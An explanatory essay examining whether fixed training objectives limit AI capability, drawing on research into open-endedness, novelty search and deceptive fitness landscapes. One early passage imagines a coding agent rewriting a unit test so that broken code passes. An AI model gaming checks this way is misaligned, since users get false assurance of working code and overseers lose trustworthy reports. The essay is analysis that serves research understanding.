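# Do fixed objectives limit how capable AI can become, and would competition push developers to drop them?

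## What a fixed objective is, and how the argument runs

Developers build most AI systems by choosing a measure of success and then searching, usually through automatic training, for a system that scores well on it. Some researchers suspect that this method limits what AI can become, since evolution, science and technology have often produced their best results without aiming for them. If aiming at a stated goal does hold AI back, competition between developers may favor systems built without one.

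An objective is any measure of success by which a search, a training run or an agent ranks outcomes. It is *fixed* if somebody sets it in advance and leaves it unchanged while the system searches or learns. A single AI system usually has several objectives at once, so an argument that starts with one can end in a claim about another without anyone noticing.

### Three things called an objective

A coding agent is a large language model (a program that has learned to predict text) which can also run commands and edit files. Its *training objective* is the measure that training optimizes. At first that measure is prediction error. The model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of a text, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the fragment that actually came next. Later, the measure might be the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) that the model's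 code passes.

Its *given goal* is whatever a user or designer asks of the finished system, such as finding and fixing the bug that crashes a payment page. The agent's *own goal* is the one it has come to pursue, which may match neither. If training has rewarded the agent for passing tests and it cannot find the bug, it might rewrite the test so that the broken page passes. That behavior would suggest that its own goal was to pass the test, even though the user wanted a working page.

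Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, draw a similar distinction between the explicit incentives of a search, meaning the pressure that actually drives it, and the incentives of the agents it produces. They distinguish both from the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes unwritten wishes such as not causing harm. Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat for the sake of argument as a search for beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, which on its face has nothing to do with intelligence, yet it produced humans. Humans in turn pursue food and sex rather than reproductive fitness itself, so they use birth control. Much AI safety research treats this kind of gap as a hazard. Ecoffet and colleagues agree, but they also think that nearly everything of moral worth in human life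 came from people getting free of evolution's incentive.

Fixing one of these objectives does not fix the others. A company may train a model once, on one unchanging measure, and its customers will then give it thousands of different goals. Conversely, a search with no target outcome may produce agents that people can direct fairly easily afterwards. Evolution was not directed at producing helpful pets, but as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, breeders turned wolves into docile dogs and needed only about 30 generations to get tame foxes. So even if undirected search did produce the strongest AI systems, those systems would not necessarily stay undirected in use.

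### Directed and open-ended search

Training searches an enormous number of possible systems for a good one. In *directed search*, the designer writes down one score that reflects the outcome they want, and the search keeps whatever raises it. Reinforcement learning often works this way. An agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that anyone who knows a system's fixed reward can roughly forecast its behavior, because high-reward behavior is more probable than low-reward behavior. They see no similar basis for forecasting what open-ended systems will do.

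*Open-ended search* keeps what is new or interesting and builds on it. In *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that would themselves generate general AI, Clune (2019) imagines robots in a simulated San Francisco. A directed search might score each robot by its distance from a chosen rooftop, whereas an open-ended search could keep any robot that reaches a place no earlier robot has been. To keep finding new places, the robots would need to walk, climb stairs, take elevators, open doors and eventually pick locks, though nobody had set any of these skills as a goal. Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects for unfamiliar behavior and ignores progress toward a goal, works this way.

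Other systems do not even reward novelty. In Tierra, a simulation from 1991, small programs copied themselves inside a shared computer memory, and the only goals were to survive and replicate. Evolution started from one hand-written program and produced parasites, then parasites that preyed on those parasites. Tierra is an *objective-free* search in the sense that it has no target outcome, though like every search it still has a rule for which candidates to keep and which to remove.

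Methods in this field often use an *archive*, a store of earlier results from which a search can branch again. The archive can also be used to judge whether a result is new. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) applies novelty search to robots in a maze, and its archive holds the places where earlier robots ended up. Each new endpoint gets a novelty score based on a comparison with the current robots' endpoints and the stored ones. Once the archive reaches its fixed size, a new endpoint is added only if it is more novel than the least novel entry, which it replaces.

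A *stepping stone* is an intermediate result that scores poorly or looks irrelevant but makes a later success reachable. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which uses technology that had been developed for radar. Engineers judging early radar sets by how well they heated food would have discarded them. Researchers call it *deception* when a score penalizes the steps that lead to the best solution, and critics regard deception as the basic problem with objectives. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) makes this criticism but cautions that objectives can still be useful and that combining search with and without objectives can help.

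Hybrids are common. Quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions, each the best of its kind by a given score, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. A solution that evolved in one category can replace the best solution in another if it scores higher, which is Clune's equivalent of radar technology finding a use in the kitchen. The search has no single overall goal, but it still maximizes an ordinary score within each category.

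Open-ended search also changes the designer's job. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, or to an organization that allocates research funds. The designer sets the conditions and waits to see what they produce. The worry about systems that nobody has directed toward a specific goal starts with this indirect control.

### The argument in five premises

The argument starts from a claim that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind make in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024): any AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match must be open-ended. Roughly, this means that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The researchers call these things *artifacts*, which can be designs, proofs or trained game-players. Getting from this claim to a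 conclusion about competition takes four more steps.

1. Superhuman AI must be open-ended.
2. A system held to a fixed objective cannot be open-ended.
3. So specified-goal systems, which designers have built or instructed to pursue a stated goal, have a capability ceiling: a level of performance they cannot pass however much computation they get.
4. The gap between specified-goal systems and open-ended ones is large enough to decide competition.
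5. Developers in a race, where being ahead brings a large reward, take the more capable option.

Conclusion: specified-goal systems lose out to open-ended ones.

Hughes and colleagues argue for premise 1, and the later steps are inferences that others may draw from it. In their pages on society, they mention markets and nation states only as collectives that AI will affect. Their conclusion and appendices don't discuss developers racing or one kind of system driving out another. They come closest when they say that the fastest path to superhuman AI will combine open-ended algorithms with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They also don't recommend giving up human control, and they consider people's ability to guide an open-ended system one of the minimum requirements for it to be worth building.

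The plainest support for Premise 2 comes from Sheth and colleagues, who contrast "traditional" systems that optimize fixed objectives with open-ended ones that explore without an explicit goal. But they also adopt the 2024 definition of open-endedness, which concerns only the artifacts and the observer, not objectives. The absence of a goal is therefore an additional claim about what open-ended systems are usually like. Hughes and colleagues are more cautious. They say that such systems *often* lack well-defined objectives, and that how to direct one toward an objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

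One of their own examples counts against premise 2, and another supports it. They consider AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Yet its objective, winning at Go, never changed. They also observe that a system whose objective is to pass a Turing test (being mistaken for a human in conversation) need produce nothing new once it passes. The difference seems to be whether a system can complete its objective. AlphaGo played against itself, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent. If so, premise 2 is plausible for objectives that a system can complete and doubtful for the rest.

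FunSearch is an example of this difficulty. A language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become material for the next round. Hughes and colleagues list its mathematical discoveries among the achievements of open-ended systems, and Sheth and colleagues use it to illustrate how costly open-ended AI can be. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, classify it as search with a fixed objective and a fixed checker. All of them can be right, because "open-ended" describes what a system produces and "fixed objective" describes how it selects. Premise 2 therefore needs an argument that a system with a fixed objective can't be open-ended.

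Premises 1 and 2 together imply that no system held to a fixed objective is superhuman across a wide range of tasks. Premise 3, however, is about specified-goal systems, and a specified goal can change. Suppose a scientist gives an agent a new goal every morning, based on the previous day's results. The scientist is using a specified-goal system, and the two together might keep producing novelties for years. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe a process in which people and AI systems build on each other's knowledge. Reaching premise 3 therefore requires assuming either that the goal stays fixed or that the person setting the goals becomes a bottleneck.

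There are also attempts to argue for a ceiling directly. Cao and Yang do it with a ladder of autonomy:

- On the lowest rung, a system answers within a frame that people supply, without running an improvement loop of its own.
- One rung up, it proposes, checks and improves, but the checker never changes. Here they put FunSearch and coding agents with unit tests.
- Higher still are systems that build some of their own reusable concepts, while people go on supplying the tasks and the standards.
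- A system on the top rung would revise its own standards as well, and in July 2026 they judged that rung to be empty.

Cao and Yang think the top rung matters because a fixed checker cannot reward an idea whose value shows only later. The concept of entropy, for example, proved its worth through theories and technologies that came after it. This is a good reason to expect fixed checkers to miss certain discoveries, but it does not establish a capability ceiling. The ladder ranks systems by autonomy, and a system on a low rung could still outperform everyone at the tasks people care about. Their remedy also includes new objectives that reward a system for improving its concepts, so they are not proposing to drop objectives altogether.

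Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, give a short proof that if more experience never hurts, and performance under a given purpose has an upper bound, then performance must level off whatever the computing power. But a chess engine's win rate also has an upper bound, at 100%, and the engine can still beat every human. Hughes and colleagues predict that models trained on passively collected data will soon stop improving through scale alone. This prediction is easy to confuse with premise 3, but it concerns a limit set by a fixed dataset, which an agent with one unchanging reward and a steady supply of fresh experience would escape.

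Premise 4 depends on how high the ceiling is, and it may be too high to matter in any contest that developers are actually in. Premise 1 does not help here, since it makes open-endedness necessary for superhuman AI but not sufficient. Lacking an objective is also not enough to make something open-ended. Television static has no objective, yet once a viewer has learned the pattern of the noise, there is nothing further to discover in it. A developer who drops the fixed objective gives up a source of direction and gains, at first, only the possibility of something better.

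Two comparisons give some reason to expect a large gain from dropping fixed objectives. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies working toward the same technology. One has free basic research and open sharing, while in the other a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society looks likely to fall far behind, though the free one may also stumble on weapons it would rather not have found. They use this metaphor to show how unclear the right design is. Clune comes closer to a forecast. He thinks, though with high uncertainty, that algorithms which generate AI automatically will more likely than not reach general AI before researchers do so by assembling the parts by hand, partly because such algorithms can use ever more computing power. But he is comparing automatic with manual design, and one can automate the design of an AI system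 while holding it to a fixed target. Clune considers that option too, but thinks open-ended search is more likely to work for so ambitious a purpose.

Premise 5 is about people rather than algorithms. Here "more capable" has to mean more capable at something a developer wants, and soon enough to matter in the race. Open-ended search can be slow to produce results. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find one new method for packing items into bins, and nobody can predict when such a search will succeed. They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which a developer who pushes any two gives up some of the third. A racing developer might well sacrifice safety, as the argument supposes, but could equally sacrifice novelty. For products such as self-driving cars, where a surprising maneuver is usually a bad one, Sheth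 and colleagues expect developers to limit novelty for the sake of speed and reliability.

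## The 2024 claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Premise 1 comes from a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting new experiments. Hughes and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their definition of open-endedness is precise enough to check against examples, and the first two premises depend on how one reads it.

### Novel and learnable

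In the definition, a *system* produces artifacts one after another. An *observer* uses the artifacts seen so far to predict later ones. The *loss*, written ℓ(t, T), is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to number t. If the process involves chance, the loss is the average error.

A system is open-ended to an observer if its artifacts meet two conditions:

- *Novelty*: for any fixed t, some later artifact is always harder to predict. Whichever artifact T one picks, there is a T′ after it with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
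- *Learnability*: for any fixed T, a longer history lowers the error. If t′ is later than t and both come before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A program could invent a language, add one grammar rule to it every day, and write a daily text that uses all the rules so far. Someone who has read the first t texts knows t rules, so text T contains T − t rules that are new to them. If the loss counts these new rules, then ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

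| Texts read so far | Loss on text 4 | Loss on text 5 | Loss on text 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loss rises along each row, so the texts stay novel, and falls down each column, so they are learnable. The program is open-ended as long as it keeps adding rules and the reader keeps remembering them.

Novelty allows stretches in which artifacts get no harder to predict, provided that a harder one eventually comes along. It also doesn't require surprise to grow without limit. If ℓ(t, T) = 1 − t/T, the loss is higher for later artifacts and falls as the observer sees more of them, but it never reaches 1. An observer who has seen one artifact would have a loss of 0.99 on the hundredth and 0.999 on the thousandth. A system can therefore be open-ended forever while the increase in surprise shrinks to almost nothing.

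Learnability is stricter, because a single artifact that doesn't help the observer predict later ones violates it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which a longer history may raise the loss, as long as this is unlikely.

Television static fails the novelty condition because it stops surprising viewers once they have learned its pattern. Constantly switching to arbitrary new channels may keep surprising them, but it fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help them predict the next one.

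### Who is watching, and for how long

A system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not predict the designs, but it could not learn from them either. An engineering student would find them surprising and instructive. An alien with vast knowledge of flight might understand every design and find none of them new. The researchers give priority to human observers because the purpose of the research is to produce things people value.

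The choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. For example, a student who follows another laboratory's papers will ignore the fonts and study the methods, so only a surprising method counts as novel. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones, and call the system open-ended because of them.

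This rule leaves the definition open to an objection from the researchers Stepney and Hickinbotham. According to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), they argue that truly open-ended behavior will move outside any measure people define in advance. Hughes and colleagues disagree, and their partial answer is that the observer keeps learning, so the standard for what is new changes along with the artifacts. But the loss stays fixed. An observer who judges Go programs only by how often they win would miss a new style of play that wins just as often. The dispute is still open. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no consensus on how to define open-ended evolution and, like Stepney and Hickinbotham, favors studying the mechanisms behind it.

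Hughes and colleagues call a system *infinitely* open-ended if it remains open-ended however long the observer watches, and *finitely* open-ended if it does so only up to some time horizon. (The finite definition has to be read slightly loosely, because no later artifact exists to be harder to predict than the last one.) AdA, an agent trained on tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues give it a horizon of about that length.

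Human memory also sets a horizon. Someone who read increasingly complex Wikipedia articles might find them new and learnable for years, but would eventually start to forget the early ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle to learn the chain rule.

### Which systems count

In AlphaGo's case, the artifacts are its *policies*, the successive versions of the player that training produced. People who studied these versions' moves did better against the program, but further training kept producing versions that could beat them.

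AdA's simulated world has 25 billion possible tasks, and its training favors the tasks the agent can currently learn most from. An observer sees the agent solve more and more kinds of task, in an order that makes some sense. POET, another example, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them. Random changes to the courses provide the novelty, and because each change is small, an observer can predict a course well from its ancestors. POET also moves agents between courses, which lets them cross some courses they could not learn through direct training.

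Each of these systems works only in a narrow domain. Foundation models are general, but Hughes and colleagues do not count them as open-ended if they learned from a fixed dataset. An observer who had fully modeled that dataset would no longer be surprised by the model's outputs, like a viewer who has learned the odds of television noise.

This verdict is narrow, because no person could model a large part of the internet. Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may look open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough, though they think its limits show on narrower tasks such as planning. They also mention two ways a model could get beyond its fixed dataset. Developers retrain their models on new data, some of which comes from the models' interactions with people. A model also responds to its context, the material it is given to work on, so it could in principle keep combining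 ideas in new ways if something outside it checked the results.

### From superhuman ability to open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue for premise 1 in only a few sentences. Open-ended invention is how people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They conclude that such an AI must be open-ended too.

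The argument leaves several steps unstated. The wide range of tasks presumably includes research. To outdo every researcher, a system would have to find results that researchers had not found, and these would be novel to them. The results would also have to be learnable, or people could not use them as knowledge. The last step is the hardest to defend, that the system would have to keep producing such results because research never runs out of problems.

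They made a separate forecast that scaling on passively collected data would soon stop bringing improvements. One reason was that good text and images were running out. Another was that a dataset that could teach open-ended discovery would have to show how ideas and inventions develop, which people seldom record well. They thought such a dataset was possible, but that nobody was likely to collect it efficiently in advance. They expected faster progress from systems that work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

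Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if scale alone produced a superhuman AI, that AI could still be open-ended. Developers have also changed their methods since 2024, which makes the forecast harder to test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as the initial training on large datasets.

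### How much novelty a superhuman system needs

Outperforming every human would take a great deal of novelty, but perhaps only a finite amount. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system should reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could meet even this demanding standard after a finite number of advances and then never produce anything new again.

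A defender of premise 1 can reply that people would learn from the system, so it would have to keep improving to stay ahead of them, as AlphaGo did during training. Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 levels for a related reason. Better tools make people more capable, and in the extreme case people could build a superintelligence and use it to match any other.

But a system can stay ahead without doing anything new. Pocket calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, and studying calculators won't help people catch up. The reply works much better for research. A program can keep winning at Go with the same strategy, but a theorem can be discovered only once, so a system must keep producing new results to remain superhuman at research. This supports the weaker premise that superhuman AI must be open-ended over some long but finite period.

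Premise 1 is hard to defend in the infinite sense. Hegelich and colleagues point out that every physical system is finite, so no single machine can produce novelty without limit. Any endless supply would have to come partly from outside the machine. Hughes and colleagues can accept this, since they describe discovery as an interaction with a source of evidence, but then the open-ended system is the machine together with its surroundings.

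AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, poses a further difficulty for the claim. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights as evidence comes in and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No agent can achieve a higher expected reward averaged over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. The most intelligent agent possible, by this measure of average reward, therefore does not need endless novelty. AIXI also maximizes the reward it is given, so maximizing a reward cannot by itself limit capability.

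No computer can run AIXI, which limits what we can learn from it about real systems. An agent in a world as complicated as ours might also never become certain enough to stop exploring. The example shows only that great intelligence does not logically require endless novelty.

#### The process and its product

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what one treats as its artifacts. In AlphaGo's case, they are the versions that appear during training. If the developers stop training and keep the last version, it is still superhuman at Go, but no new versions appear. One could treat its games as the artifacts instead, since no two need be the same, but an observer who had fully modeled this fixed player would no longer be surprised by them. Hughes and colleagues exclude models trained on fixed datasets for the same reason.

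A superhuman system might therefore be the finished product of an open-ended process without being open-ended itself. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that AIXI should be compared with a model's design and training algorithm, not with a trained model.

The best reply is again about research. A Go program can keep winning after its training ends, but a researcher has to build on earlier results. A model with fixed internals could do this by running experiments, keeping notes and rereading them. The open-ended system would then be the model together with its notes, its laboratory and perhaps its human colleagues. This saves a version of premise 1, but it also gives developers an option that the argument about competition leaves out, which is to run an open-ended process in the laboratory and sell finished systems that pursue whatever goals customers specify.

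#### When people can no longer follow

A system might also become so capable that people stop learning from it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. At some point in its training, average players can no longer work out how to improve by studying its play, although experts can. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended to average players. If the same happened to every human in every field, the AI would be superhuman without being open-ended to any of us, so premise 1 would be false for human observers.

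One answer to this is to change the observer. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, and AI systems, which may have better memories than people, could find each other's work learnable long after people had lost track. The other answer is to treat learnability as a design requirement. Hughes and colleagues argue that people cannot oversee artifacts they don't understand, and that any open-ended system worth building must therefore help its human observers keep understanding what it produces. This is reasonable, but it changes premise 1 from a claim about what superhuman AI must be like into a claim about what it should be like, and developers in a race may not meet that requirement.

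### Novelty without progress

A system can meet both conditions and still not get better at anything. The program that adds grammar rules is open-ended, though a beginner could write it in an afternoon. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism of the 2024 definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, arguing that an agent may keep producing new and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance.

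Hughes and colleagues give a related warning that open-ended systems may not explore a problem fully. They mention researchers who found strategies that defeat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Even after producing a long series of novel policies, the program still had a large gap in what it could handle.

An experiment with language models shows that more novelty does not always bring more progress. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents inhabit a simulated world and produce written artifacts. The researchers varied the conditions and scored the texts for complexity, using measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and compressibility. Agents in the "Creative" condition wrote the most complex texts, with an average score of 0.73, though only a modest share of their texts was highly novel. The "Abundance" and "Artifact Cost" conditions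 had higher rates of novelty but scored only 0.63 and 0.60, and their extra novelty was mostly noise that later texts did not build on. The researchers conclude that novelty should count as open-endedness only if artifacts also persist, lead to long chains of later artifacts and become more complex. The learnability condition in the 2024 definition already excludes pure noise, but the definition does not include these other requirements.

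An observer can misjudge how creative a system is. Cao and Yang give the example of the Automated Mathematician, an early program by Lenat that seemed to invent interesting mathematical concepts by making random changes to small pieces of code. Lenat later realized that much of this apparent creativity came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. Cao and Yang conclude that one should test such a system by removing parts of it and seeing what it can still do, because an observer's impression of novelty is not enough.

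These criticisms don't refute premise 1, which claims only that open-endedness is necessary. They weaken premise 4 more. If a trivial program can be open-ended, then open-endedness alone gives a developer no advantage, and any advantage has to come from the particular kind of open-ended system.

### A fixed objective inside an open-ended system

AlphaGo was open-ended by the 2024 definition even though its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, so premise 2 is false as a general rule. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position* that novelty and learnability alone do not guarantee that a system is aligned with human values. They also describe open-ended AI as having no fixed objective, but that does not follow from those two conditions either.

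Other cases support this. Hughes and colleagues attribute the leveling off of AdA and POET to the limited range of tasks and obstacle courses, and in AdA's case also to the size of its neural network, not to their objectives. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It bases the training on *regret*, the gap between the reward a team gets and the reward it could have got, and the paper argues that the method meets the 2024 definition.

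However, Hughes and colleagues say that directing an open-ended system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. They are concerned with broad domains, such as all of mathematics or all proteins, where a system might get stuck producing obscure theorems or useless molecules. In Go, the rules keep the search manageable, and people care about the results largely because people invented the game. AlphaGo therefore shows that a system with a fixed objective can be open-ended in a narrow domain, but not whether the same is possible in broad ones.

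A defender of premise 2 could say that AlphaGo's novelty would eventually run out. Go is a finite game with a perfect strategy, and Hughes and colleagues agree that an observer who knew this strategy would never find a policy novel. If training ever reached perfect play, nothing would be left to improve, so winning at Go would be a goal that a system can complete, though only in the very distant future.

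In that scenario, however, learning stops because there is nothing left to learn about the game. Zhu and Van Roy prove that learning can go on forever under a fixed reward if the environment is rich enough. They study *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. Each action's average reward depends on facts about the environment, θ, that the agent does not know. The *bit-equivalent* B(ρ) of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to choose actions that earn ρ on average. Formally, B(ρ) is the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ, where I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action reveals about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

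Most standard bandits fail this test. If there are only eight actions, three bits are enough to specify the best one, so the agent soon has nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It can be pictured as an endless row of switches. In each round, the agent may turn on any finite number of them, and each one it turns on adds a hidden value to the reward. The values average −1, but about one in six is positive. Turning on switches at random therefore loses points on average, but an agent that learns which switches have positive values can always find more of them.

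A modified version of a standard learning method achieves open-ended learning in this environment, even though the rule for calculating the reward never changes. The standard method fails because it considers all the switches at once and never arrives at a finite choice. Methods that consider only a fixed number of switches also fail, because they run out of things to learn.

In a variant of the problem, the reward is always either 0 or 1, so its average can never exceed 1. The environment is still open-ended, because each further step toward the maximum requires more information. Learning can therefore continue without end even when the score is capped, though the gains in performance may become smaller and smaller. Zhu and Van Roy have shown that a fixed reward does not rule out open-ended learning in principle. However, they use their own definition of open-endedness and built an endless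 supply of useful facts into their example, so they have not shown that real tasks are like this.

An objective can also reward learning itself. Genewein and colleagues describe agents that seek whatever information will most reduce their uncertainty. This goal is fixed, but the agent moves on from anything it has already understood. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether it is possible to optimize directly for open-endedness. If it is, open-endedness could itself be a fixed objective, and premise 2 would at most apply to objectives that describe a particular outcome.

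### Stricter definitions

Some other definitions would exclude AlphaGo. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, calls a system strongly open-ended only if it changes the effective rules by which it reaches new states. A system with fixed rules may behave in many different ways, but its range of possible behaviors is set from the start. Hegelich and colleagues similarly argue that a system can keep improving within a fixed set of concepts without ever becoming able to form new ones.

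Genewein and colleagues draw a similar distinction using the work of Margaret Boden, who divided creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and transforming the field itself. They classify AlphaGo's most famous move, which astonished commentators in 2016, as exploratory, and suggest that superintelligence may require the transformative kind. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this by seeing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought that the AI systems of 2025 clearly could not.

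These definitions do not seem to rescue premise 2, because a system can have a fixed objective without having fixed concepts. Physicists replaced Newton's concepts with Einstein's but kept judging theories largely by how well they predicted observations. An AI system could likewise keep revising its concepts while pursuing the same goal. Cao and Yang would object that no existing measure can capture the value of some new concepts. They distinguish this problem from slow feedback, as when a drug takes years to test but the standard of success is clear from the start. Prediction in physics looks more like the drug case, because an experiment may take decades but people know in advance what would count as success.

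Cao and Yang also cite a theorem by Avestimehr and colleagues about systems that retrain themselves. If retraining never widens the range of outputs a system can produce, the system cannot discover anything outside its original range on its own. This limits autonomous discovery, but the limit comes from the range of possible outputs and applies whether or not the system has a fixed objective.

A stricter definition also makes premise 1 harder to support. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must keep producing things that are new and learnable. AlphaGo did this without changing the rules of Go or inventing a new game, so their claim doesn't show that an AI would have to rewrite its own rules or concepts to outperform people across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues think it might have to, but they also suggest that large groups of AI systems could become superhuman even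 if no individual system can form new concepts. The overall argument needs "open-ended" to mean the same thing in both premises, but AlphaGo contradicts premise 2 under the 2024 definition, and premise 1 still lacks an argument under the stricter one.

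## When rewarding progress toward a goal prevents reaching it

A system with a fixed objective might stay open-ended and still hit a capability ceiling, as premise 3 claims. Critics of objectives mainly attribute such a ceiling to deception, where steps that raise a score lead away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they must first push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

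A search along a line of eleven positions illustrates the mechanism. Each position has a fixed score, and the aim is to find the position with the highest one.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

A search that starts at position 0, moves one position at a time and accepts only improvements will climb to position 4 and stop there, because both neighboring positions score 3. More computing power won't help, because the search would only reject the same two moves again. For this method, a score of 4 is a capability ceiling in the strict sense.

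Now suppose the scores stay the same, but the search keeps an archive of every position it has reached instead of discarding low-scoring ones. On each try, it picks a stored position at random, regardless of score, and takes a random step left or right from there. It eventually branches from positions 5, 6 and 7 and crosses the valley. Getting from position 0 to position 10 takes 110 tries on average.

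The search would also succeed if it could jump four positions at once, because it could go straight from position 4 to position 8, which scores 5. If the score were the position number, single steps would be enough. Deception therefore depends on the score, the available moves and the rule for what to keep. Lehman and Stanley blame the pursuit of the objective, while other researchers have kept the objective and changed the rest.

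### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the more successful ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Success usually means a high score. Novelty search selects for unfamiliar behavior instead, in four steps:

1. The designer decides how to describe behavior, for instance by the point where a robot ends up in a maze.
2. The algorithm tests each candidate x and finds the k most similar behaviors in the current population and the archive. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ is the nearest behavior, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on.
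3. If the novelty is above a threshold, the behavior goes into the archive, so later candidates gain little by repeating it.
4. The candidates with the highest novelty become the parents of the next generation.

With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbors has a novelty of 3. One that stops in an unexplored corner, 30, 40 and 50 units from its nearest neighbors, has a novelty of 40 and is much more likely to become a parent. The algorithm checks whether any robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop. (Novelty is arguably an objective too, but it does not measure progress toward the goal.)

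Lehman and Stanley explain the idea with a robot learning to walk. The first robots all fall over. Rewarding distance favors the one that falls farthest, but falling farther may never lead to walking. Novelty search favors any new way of falling. Once the search has tried the simple ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do something new, and eventually has to take steps.

This works partly because of NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm that Lehman and Stanley used. NEAT starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so the search tends to try simple behaviors before complicated ones.

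### Mazes and walking robots

In the maze experiments, each simulated robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and had a fixed time to drive through the maze. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT. One selected robots for novelty, one selected those whose final position was closest to the goal in a straight line, and one chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robot tests per run.

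| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, while objective-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, a dead end runs close to the goal, and a robot must drive away from the goal before it can reach it. Choosing parents by their distance from the goal worked no better there than choosing them at random.

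The walking experiment had 50 runs for each method. Objective-based search selected robots for the distance they covered in 15 simulated seconds, while novelty search compared their positions second by second. The best robot in each run walked an average of 4.04 meters with novelty search and 2.88 meters with objective-based search, and the longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 meters, respectively. More than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

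The walking result may depend on the details of the setup. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project inspired by this work, objective-based search beat novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. This contrary result is weak evidence because it comes from one student project.

The maze result has held up better. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), Herel, Zogatova and colleagues rebuilt the mazes and used a different neural network and a simpler evolutionary algorithm. On the hard maze, objective-based search failed in all 50 runs, and novelty search succeeded in 23. They also tried scattering rewards around the maze at random and giving each reward only to the first robot to reach it. This succeeded in 35 runs, although the rewards contained no information about where the goal was.

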